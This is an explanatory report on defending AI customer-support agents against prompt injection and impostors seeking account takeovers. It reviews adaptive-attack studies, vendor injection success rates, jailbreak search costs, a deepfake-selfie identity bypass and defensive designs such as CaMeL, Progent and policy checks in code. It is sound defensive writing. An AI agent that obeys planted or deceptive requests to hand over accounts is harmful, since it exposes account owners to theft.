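Many published defences looked nearly perfect when their designers tested them on fixed lists of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve of them with attacks adapted to each defence. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, used automated attacks and a competition with more than 500 people.

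| Type of defence | Number tested | Attack success rate after adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Extra or rearranged instructions | 3 | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on attacks | 3 | 96% for one, 100% for the other two |
| Filters | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| Hidden tests that reveal whether text has misled a model | 2 | Above 80% for one, 76 to 95% for the other |

Two of the instruction defences had let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, and one of the trained models had let through only 2%. The rates in the table can't be used to rank the defences because they come from different tests, some of which were about harmful content rather than an agent's actions.

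Combining several filters didn't solve the problem either. Many successful attack messages looked harmless, so a filter strict enough to stop them would also have blocked many legitimate ones.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large amounts of computing power, and the automated attackers could see a filter's verdict and confidence score after each attempt. A thief in a support chat sees only the agent's replies and may run out of attempts, so he would probably succeed less often. The study is better evidence that a low success rate for a fixed list of attacks can be badly misleading. Nasr and colleagues still recommend filters as a limited defence against unsophisticated attackers. For example, a filter might stop people who copy a method from a Telegram video, once the company has seen the video too.

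### The current figures

Developers report some of their own results in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. The card for Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic published in July 2026, includes a test of indirect prompt injection. Against Opus 5, a single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rates were 3.1% and 20.0%.

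Anthropic also tested its models against stronger attacks, with and without filters. The table shows how many scenarios had at least one successful attack. The models could reason before acting in all of these tests.

| Model and setting | Attempts per scenario | Without filters | With filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, writing code | 200 | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Opus 5, operating a computer | 200 | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
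| Opus 4.8, operating a computer | 200 | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5, browsing the web | 10 | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Mythos 5, browsing the web | 10 | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

Filters made a very large difference in the browser but almost none when the model operated a computer. The browser's filters were the strongest, screening both incoming text and outgoing tool calls. A perfect result in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, and attackers who could practise against those filters might succeed more often.

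The coding result may also be too favourable, because the automated attacker had practised on earlier models, not Opus 5. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target and risk detection with every attempt.

Models have improved quickly by this measure. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers with 200 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 in 78.6% of computer-use scenarios, or 57.1% with safeguards. Those percentages match 11 and 8 scenarios out of 14, so this was probably the same test that Opus 5 failed only once in July.

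Outside measurements vary more. Gray Swan (2026), a security company that also tests privately for AI developers, launched a public tracker in December and says it funds the tracker itself. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. A company that picks a model on price alone could lose most of the benefit of this training.

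Other tests are less reassuring, even about the leading models. *ENT-IPI Bench* (Cohen and Segal, 2026) reports that all eight models tested as workplace agents failed most of 147 attack scenarios. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and every model failed at least once.

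All these figures are for instructions planted in material the agent reads. OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of attacks typed directly into a chat and 97.13% of indirect ones, according to Cross (2026) in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*.

Cisco tested 15 models against attacks using single messages and whole conversations. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% to 24.7% when attackers could continue the conversation. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. The rate fell for three Amazon models, so the success rate over a conversation can't be estimated by simply scaling up the single-message rate.

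A high score on prompt injection tests also doesn't show that a model will resist a false story. GPT-5.6 Sol was OpenAI's most robust model against prompt injection when it came out, yet it failed 36% of the shop conversations in which Hashemi Rad and colleagues gave the customer a persona and a prepared story.

### Can anyone remove prompt injection completely?

David C, writing for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, doubted that training and filters could make the model refuse. He feared that prompt injection would follow the same course as database attacks through web forms. Developers put databases behind many websites before protecting them, the attacks peaked around 2010, and it took a decade of breaches before safer defaults made them rare. Prompt injection may have no equivalent fix. He advised companies to treat it as a permanent risk and to consider not using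 a language model in systems where that risk is unacceptable.

OpenAI has said that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (Fortune, 2025). But The Decoder reports that the company is optimistic that finding attacks early and responding quickly can greatly reduce the real-world risk.

The argument for lowering the success rate is that attackers then need more attempts. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 32 on average at a success rate of 3.1% and 500 at 0.2%. Each failure also gives the company a chance to notice the attacker. David C recommends watching for failed tool calls, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works.

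*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports the cost of a related problem, getting models to help with weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, looked for reusable methods of doing this. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though the search cost more than $14,200.

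Nobody has published such prices for support agents. A cost of $14,200 would deter a thief who wanted one ordinary account, but it might not deter a group like the one that claimed to have taken Instagram usernames worth more than half a million dollars. Once such a group has a reliable method, each further theft costs very little until the company fixes the weakness. Lower rates are therefore worth having, but David C's objection still holds for an action as damaging as handing over an account.

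### How often is an alarm right?

A filter can have impressive accuracy and still be wrong in most of its alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a filter catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of honest chats, and one chat in 1,000 is an attack. Out of 100,000 chats, 100 are attacks, and the filter catches 95 of them. It also flags 1% of the 99,900 honest chats, or 999. The share of alarms that are right is:

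95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 9%

If the company blocks every flagged chat, it turns away more than ten honest customers for each attacker. If staff review the alarms instead, they may get used to dismissing them. The next table shows what happens when one number changes.

| Change, per 100,000 chats | Attacks flagged | Honest chats flagged | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 999 | 9% |
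| Filter catches 99% of attacks | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Filter wrongly flags only 0.1% of honest chats | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| One chat in 20 is an attack | 4,750 | 950 | 83% |

Reducing a filter's false alarms makes each alarm much more likely to signal a real attack, while catching more attacks barely changes that likelihood. Alarms from the same filter are also much more likely to be correct during a wave of attacks.

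A company could get a similar benefit by screening only chats that ask for a privileged action. If 2,000 of the 100,000 chats do so, including all 100 attacks, the filter flags 95 attacks and only 19 honest chats, assuming it still wrongly flags just 1% of honest chats. That rate would probably be higher, because these honest customers are making the same requests as attackers.

### A theft with nothing to detect

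OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, and that filters usually miss them. OpenAI compares detecting these attacks to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context. It also compares an AI agent to a human support worker, whose employer limits what the worker can give away because customers will sometimes be misleading.

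An attack on a help desk may consist only of a false claim to own an account. If a thief asks to change the email address on Ana's account in the same words Ana would use, a filter that reads only the message has to give both requests the same score. A filter that stopped 95% of the thieves who send this message would also stop 95% of the honest owners who send it. Screening the tool call doesn't help, because the call also contains only Ana's account name and a new address.

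The instruction hierarchy doesn't help here either. If the operator lets owners change their email address, a thief who claims to be the owner doesn't contradict any instruction. The Waterloo team trained its agents to check whether each action serves what the user asked for. That protects a user from instructions that a stranger plants in their email, but in a support chat the thief is the user, so the address change he asks for would pass the check.

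With a better model, the thief might face more questions or be caught in a contradiction, but a consistent story still wouldn't show whether he owns the account. The company needs evidence of ownership from outside the conversation, and code that blocks the account change without it.

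## Which checks outside the model stop a wrongful action?

A company can safely let the model propose an account change if ordinary software decides whether to make it, using facts that nobody can alter by typing in the chat. The software checks who is logged in, which contact details were on the account before the conversation began, and whether anyone has entered a code sent to one of them. If these facts don't support the change, the software blocks it, regardless of the model's output.

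OpenAI advises businesses that authorisation controls must keep working even when an agent is mistaken or misaligned. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue for a stricter rule, that once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger an action with harmful side effects. Every message to a public help desk is untrusted text, so by this principle the agent should never make the final decision on a privileged action.

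### A rule for changing an email address

The following pseudocode applies the principle to the change that the Instagram attackers wanted. The periods of seven and 30 days are only examples.

```
change_email(account, new_address):

    contacts = contacts on file before this conversation began

    if the server has a valid login session for this account:
        proven = someone returned a code sent to one of contacts
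    else:
        proven = recovery_proof(account)

    if not proven, or if any lookup failed:
        log the refusal and stop

    if nobody returned a code sent to new_address:
        log the refusal and stop

    notify contacts, and any contact removed in the past 30 days,
        with a link to cancel
    wait 7 days
    if nobody has cancelled:
        change the address
        let the owner undo the change for 30 days
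    log the outcome
```

The model can submit only an account name and a new address, not an assessment of whether the customer sounded genuine. The software treats both the name and the address as unverified. The verification code sent to the new address confirms only that the address works.

The company must apply the same rule to adding a phone number or a second email address. Otherwise a thief could add a contact in one conversation and use it as proof in the next. Staff should review any change that someone cancels, because after a hijacking the person who cancels may be the thief.

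### A thief and a locked-out owner

Suppose a thief opens the chat, gives Ana's account name and claims that her old email address no longer works. The model believes him and makes the tool call with his address. He has no login session, so the server asks for recovery proof and sends a code to Ana's old address, which he can't read. The function doesn't accept an explanation in place of the code. The server logs the failed attempt, and the unexpected code in Ana's inbox warns her.

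The attacker has a better chance if he steals Ana's unlocked phone, which may hold a valid session and also receive the code. Ana then depends on seeing the notice on another device and cancelling the change within the one-week waiting period.

Now suppose Ruth opened her account as a student, with a university email address and a phone number she has since given up. She has forgotten her password and never saved a recovery code. She sends the same message as the thief, and hers is true, but the software blocks her request too.

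At Reddit, too, a user who has lost their password, backup codes and login devices has no way to recover the account, according to IDPro, a professional body for people who manage digital identity.

The company could decide to take the risk and help her anyway. Whether that makes sense depends on how likely the person is to be the owner and how much harm each mistake does. A simple way to write the condition for granting a request is:

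odds that an owner is asking × strength of the evidence > harm of a theft ÷ harm of a wrongful refusal

The strength of the evidence is the probability that an owner would produce it divided by the probability that a thief would. Suppose four in five such requests come from owners, and a theft does 20 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. The odds that the requester is the owner start at 4 to 1 and must exceed 20 to 1 to justify granting the request, so the evidence needs a strength of more than 5. A story that a thief can copy word for word has a strength of only 1, so the company should refuse.

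If a theft did only three times as much harm, the same calculation would favour granting every request. But thieves would soon hear about it and more of them would apply, which would lower the odds that a request is genuine. A company therefore can't use the share of thieves it sees under a strict rule to justify a lenient one.

The help desk can still help Ruth in a smaller way by freezing an account that she says a thief controls. NIST requires less proof for this than for recovery, since a customer needs only one login factor to report another lost or stolen. NIST also lets an organisation suspend factors reported as compromised after checking a contact address. A freeze is easier to reverse than a transfer, but it still needs some proof because a stranger could use it to lock Ana out.

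### What counts as recovery proof

NIST requires more recovery proof for accounts with stronger logins.

| Account | Proof required for recovery |
|---|---|
| Password only, identity never checked | One recovery code: saved in advance, sent to an address on file, or sent to a recovery contact |
| Allows login with two factors | Two recovery codes obtained by different methods; or one recovery code and one working login factor; or a repeat of the original identity check |
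| Highest level, with identity checked in person | A match with the face, fingerprint or other biometric recorded at that meeting |

Under NIST's rules, codes sent to an email address and a phone number on file count as the same method. Someone who has only forgotten her password and can log in with another factor doesn't need account recovery, so the strict requirements apply to fewer people than it might seem.

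A saved recovery code must contain at least 64 random bits, which allows about 18 quintillion possibilities. It works once, and the organisation then issues a new one. A code sent to an address on file can be as short as six digits, so NIST limits the number of guesses and the time allowed. The code expires after ten minutes if sent by text message or voice call, after 24 hours if sent by email, and after 21 days if sent by post within the contiguous United States.

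Saved codes are hard to guess, but people lose them. A code sent to a recovery contact, such as Ruth's sister, can stay valid for an extra 24 hours to give her time to pass it on. She can phone Ruth and recognise her voice, which no help desk can do. But a thief might trick the sister with a text message, or the contact might be a former partner whom the customer never removed. NIST recommends reminding customers every year to review their recovery contacts.

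A company can keep more customers out of Ruth's position by asking for these proofs while they can still log in. NIST requires organisations to let customers register at least two recovery addresses, and encourages customers to keep two ways of logging in. An AI support agent could help by prompting a logged-in customer to replace an address that no longer accepts email.

### Identity documents, selfie videos and human staff

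A bank that recorded Ruth's passport when she opened her account can ask for it again. For most social media accounts, a passport would prove that someone is called Ruth, but not that this Ruth opened the account.

A selfie video has a similar weakness. The Decoder repeats The CyberSec Guru's claim that the Instagram attackers fed victims' public photos into AI video generators and used the resulting videos to pass Meta's automated identity check. The claim is poorly supported, like others from that blog, but the method is plausible because an account often shows its owner's face publicly. A private recording made when the account was opened would be a better reference, but a convincing fake could match that too. It seems safer to treat a selfie video as one proof among several, and never as enough on its own to change an address.

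Ruth may also want to speak to a person. The Decoder, again citing The CyberSec Guru, reports that Meta's manual review of stolen accounts takes days, by which time thieves have resold them. A human can examine evidence that the software can't, such as old receipts for advertisements bought through the account. IDPro notes that checks in the physical world are much harder to attack on a large scale, though fraud still occurs.

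Staff should work under the same rules as the agent. If they can skip the required proof, a thief will ask for a human, as callers did at the mobile carriers. Any exception should require a second employee's approval, a written reason, and the usual notice and waiting period. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, so human approval shouldn't replace a check that code can make.

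### Six patterns and a furniture shop

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways of building an agent so that untrusted text has limited influence:

- **Action selector.** The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results.
- **Plan, then execute.** The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside material.
- **Map-reduce.** A separate model with no dangerous tools reads each document and returns something simple, such as yes or no.
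- **Dual model.** One model has tools but never reads untrusted data, and another reads the data but has no tools.
- **Code, then execute.** The model writes a program for the whole task, and the program handles the untrusted data.
- **Context minimisation.** The software removes the customer's message before the model writes its final answer.

They apply some of these to a furniture retailer's chatbot, which answers questions, files returns and cancels orders. A customer can easily get around a filter that blocks off-topic messages by putting an unrelated request in the same message as a question about sofas. The filter would also let the Instagram thief through, since his request is on topic.

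The action selector is stricter. The software compares each message with a list of permitted requests and carries out only requests on the list. One suggested action is to send a customer who wants a new password to the settings page, which makes its usual checks. The agent can't change the password itself. However, it will also refuse honest requests that the developers didn't foresee. The researchers describe these trade-offs but don't measure them for the shop.

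To stop one customer from returning another's order, they recommend having the customer log in before the action, or blocking the agent from anyone else's data during the session. Both checks are sound but assume the customer can log in. A locked-out customer would still need a separate recovery procedure like the one above.

### CaMeL and Progent

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, combines the dual-model and code-writing patterns. Suppose a logged-in customer asks an assistant to send her latest invoice to her accountant. A planning model writes a short program that finds the invoice, looks up the accountant's address and sends the email. A second model, which has no tools, reads any untrusted text, and an instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step to the program. Ordinary software runs the program, records where each piece of data came from, and checks a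 security policy before each tool call.

*AgentDojo* is a common test of such designs, with simulated banking, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the attacks in it, but agents also complete fewer tasks. According to the summary in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), agents completed 77% of tasks with CaMeL's best-known configuration, compared with 84% without CaMeL, and the loss ranged from 3 to 32 percentage points across six configurations. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) extends the design to several cooperating agents and predicts that the loss should shrink as models get better at planning and writing code.

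*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks an agent's tool calls without changing the agent itself. A language model reads the user's request and writes rules about which tools the agent may use and with what values. If the user wants a summary posted to Alice on Slack, the rules allow messages to Alice and block everything else. The model can propose new rules as the agent gathers more information. A solver, a program that answers logical questions exactly, then checks whether the new rules permit anything the old ones did not. Progent applies stricter rules at once and holds looser ones for approval. In tests on AgentDojo, only 6% of updates needed approval.

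Both designs protect an honest user from text that a stranger has planted, so CaMeL makes its plan from the user's request and Progent derives its first rules from it. If a thief asks to move Ana's account to his own address, CaMeL would plan that change and Progent would write a rule that permits it. A fixed rule about ownership, added by the company, would stop him. Progent supports such rules for all tasks, and CaMeL's policy check could include one too. The rest of the design would mainly protect customers from poisoned emails and attachments.

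*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) also points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people can easily make mistakes when writing those rules by hand.

### Turning company policy into code

Most companies already have written rules about refunds and account changes. In *Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (2025), Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues at IBM tried to convert such rules into checks automatically. They first had a model match each rule to the tool it governs and write examples of requests that obey or break the rule. They then turned the examples into tests and had a model write code until the code passed. The finished checks run before each tool call, and if one fails, the agent receives an explanation and has to revise its plan.

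Checks written in code helped much more than repeating the rules in a test on 22 airline tasks where the customer wants something the policy forbids. The agent succeeded in 45% of attempts without the checks and 68.5% with them. It handled 23% of the tasks correctly in all ten attempts without the checks, 27% when the software repeated the policy before every action, and 50% with the checks.

The generated checks passed only 75% of the researchers' hand-written tests, or 82% when people had matched the rules to the tools. They failed more often on requests they should have allowed than on requests they should have blocked.

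NOMOS, one of several newer systems that address the same problem, also compiles a written policy into code, but it checks every rule for defects before using it. In an airline test, 66.3% of an unprotected agent's changes broke the policy, compared with 2.6% with NOMOS. With NOMOS, the agent made 116 changes instead of 353 and completed at least as many tasks. All three researchers work for Corners, the company that developed the system.

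Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write the rules in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. Their software allows a tool call only if all four of these conditions hold:

- at least one rule permits the action
- every requirement for it is met
- no prohibition applies
- every lookup worked

Under LeanGuard's rules, missing evidence can't count as permission. Suppose a server refuses a reset only when the customer's address differs from the stored one. If the lookup fails and the server skips the comparison, it sends the link because it found no difference.

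With honest simulated customers, unprotected agents made at least 33 forbidden changes and agents with LeanGuard made none. The share of tasks completed fell slightly, from 72.7% to 70.9%, when the software told the agent which rule it had broken. In DTap, the set of attacks that included disguised financial fraud, the researchers let the agent read records but not change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of honest tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

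The table compares how the designs handle attacks and legitimate tasks. Yu and colleagues ran Progent themselves on the banking part of AgentDojo, using the same model as for NOMOS.

| Design | Tested by | Attack success, without and with | Honest tasks completed, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent, all of AgentDojo | Shi and colleagues | 39.9% and 1.0% | 79.4% and 76.3% |
| Progent, banking only | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% and 5.6% | 79.2% and 62.5% |
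| NOMOS, banking only | Yu and colleagues | 46.5% and 0% | 79.2% and 70.8% |
| LeanGuard, reading only | Sankar and colleagues | 57.9% and 5.9% | 53.1% and 12.5% |

The banking test has only 16 honest tasks, so the difference between NOMOS and Progent on them is not statistically significant. Twelve of Progent's 16 remaining failures came from two requests to pay a bill in which the user didn't name the recipient. Progent's rules couldn't specify an account that the request didn't mention, so the attacker's account number got through. NOMOS allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or paid before.

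That rule works for a bank customer's own assistant, but it would fail at a help desk, where a thief can give his own address.

A check outside the agent may also depend on a language model. *PolicyGuard* (2026) has a second model read the conversation and approve each change. This catches an agent that forgets to ask for confirmation, but it assumes the user is honest, and a thief's story could mislead both models. *VeriGuard* (2025) uses formally verified code, but a language model fills in the values that the code checks. If one of those values is "identity confirmed" and the model takes it from the chat, the proof does not protect against an impostor.

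LeanGuard takes its facts from the company's database and its own record of events. When a change needs the customer's confirmation, she confirms that exact change on a trusted screen outside the chat, and the confirmation works only once. In the ServiceNow attack, by contrast, the attacker could approve the agent's action by replying in his own conversation.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Seven months before the Instagram takeovers became known, Meta published its own rule for this kind of agent. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties:

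- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy input
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally

Meta wrote that an agent should have at most two of these three in one session until someone can reliably detect prompt injection. An agent that needs all three must not act on its own, but needs human approval or "another reliable means of validation".

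An agent that recovers accounts has all three properties, because it reads messages from strangers (A), reaches account systems (B) and changes logins (C). Meta could have removed A by serving only customers who had already proved their identity, but then the agent couldn't help people who were locked out. Removing B by keeping the agent away from account systems would have limited it to general advice. Without C, the agent could still have explained the procedure and passed the customer to a recovery page. If Meta kept all three, its rule required every reset to be supervised or validated.

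The rule's example of a travel assistant could easily be misapplied to account recovery. The assistant asks the customer to confirm each booking, which works because she has every reason to stop a booking she didn't want. In account recovery, the person making the request may be a thief, who would confirm it. The approval has to come from the account owner through a contact on file, or from an employee who can see independent evidence.

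It isn't public whether Meta applied the rule to its support tool. Even if it did, following the rule probably wouldn't have exposed the fault. The comparison between the two email addresses was supposed to be the validation, so a reviewer could have marked the requirement as met. The rule requires a reliable check but includes no way to test whether a check is reliable. Passing customers to a recovery page might not have helped either, if that page relied on the same faulty code.

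An employee who had to approve each reset might have noticed the fault if the screen showed both the requested address and the one on file. But some honest owners also ask for a reset to be sent to an unfamiliar address after a hijacking, so a single mismatch might not have seemed strange, though dozens in one afternoon probably would have.

Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't cover some risks, such as agents with excessive privileges, and that designs that follow it can still fail. It recommends several layers of protection.

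### What if the check is wrong?

Developers can test a short function far more thoroughly than a language model, because it has few relevant cases and each has one right answer. The Instagram takeovers are still a good objection to relying on checks in code, since Meta had one and it failed. A faulty check can also do more damage than a model that is easily tricked, because it gives the same wrong answer every time.

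For a password reset, the most important tests use an address and an account that don't belong together.

| Address in the test request | Correct result |
|---|---|
| No connection with any account | Refuse |
| Belongs to a different account | Refuse |
| Removed from this account last month | Refuse without other proof |
| Added earlier in the same conversation | Refuse |
| Missing, or the database does not respond | Refuse |
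| On file before the conversation | Send the link to the stored address |

Developers should run these tests through every route to the function, including the chat, the app and the staff tools, and repeat them after each software change. If Meta had run the test in the first row against its live system, it would have found the fault immediately.

The tests can be faulty too. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) describes a way to check them by breaking the policy code on purpose and seeing whether any test fails. For example, a developer could delete the line that compares the two addresses. If every test still passes, none of them was checking that line.

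Rules written by a model need particular care. Yu and colleagues found structural defects in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% for the shop. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the two tools needed for authentication, so no conversation could start. They also replayed old conversations to see what the rules would have blocked, and found one rule that would have refused 95.9% of the relevant calls in successful conversations. Replaying conversations with honest customers is a good way to find rules that are too strict, but it can easily miss a rule that lets thieves through.

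Sankar and colleagues prove mathematically that their software applies the rules exactly as written, but this protects accounts only if the company wrote the right rules, the database is accurate, and every important tool call passes through the check. If a second code path avoided the check, accounts would be exposed even though the proof was correct.

Alarms can catch what the tests miss, but an alarm on the total number of resets might not have exposed Meta's fault much sooner. The suspect resets averaged at most about 450 a day. If the company normally handled 20,000 a day, the attacks would have added about 2%, which ordinary daily variation could hide.

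A more useful alarm would count the resets whose link went to an address that wasn't on the account the day before. Apart from approved exceptions, that number should be zero, so even a few would justify an investigation. The alarm should compare the log of sent emails with an older copy of the contact records, because using the same comparison as the reset tool would repeat the tool's mistake.

Limiting how many changes a tool can make reduces the damage from an undiscovered fault. If Meta had allowed the tool only 50 resets a day, attackers could have made at most 2,250 between 17 April and 31 May. But a low limit also delays honest customers, and attackers could use up the day's allowance to keep owners out. A company could instead slow down only the riskiest changes, such as those made after an account recovery, and raise the limit as it gains confidence in a new tool.

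The notice, the waiting period and the undo option in the pseudocode would also help, provided they don't depend on the faulty check. If a thief gets past the comparison, Ana still receives a notice at her old address and has a week to cancel. When enough owners cancel changes they never requested, the company learns that something is wrong and can stop the pending changes.
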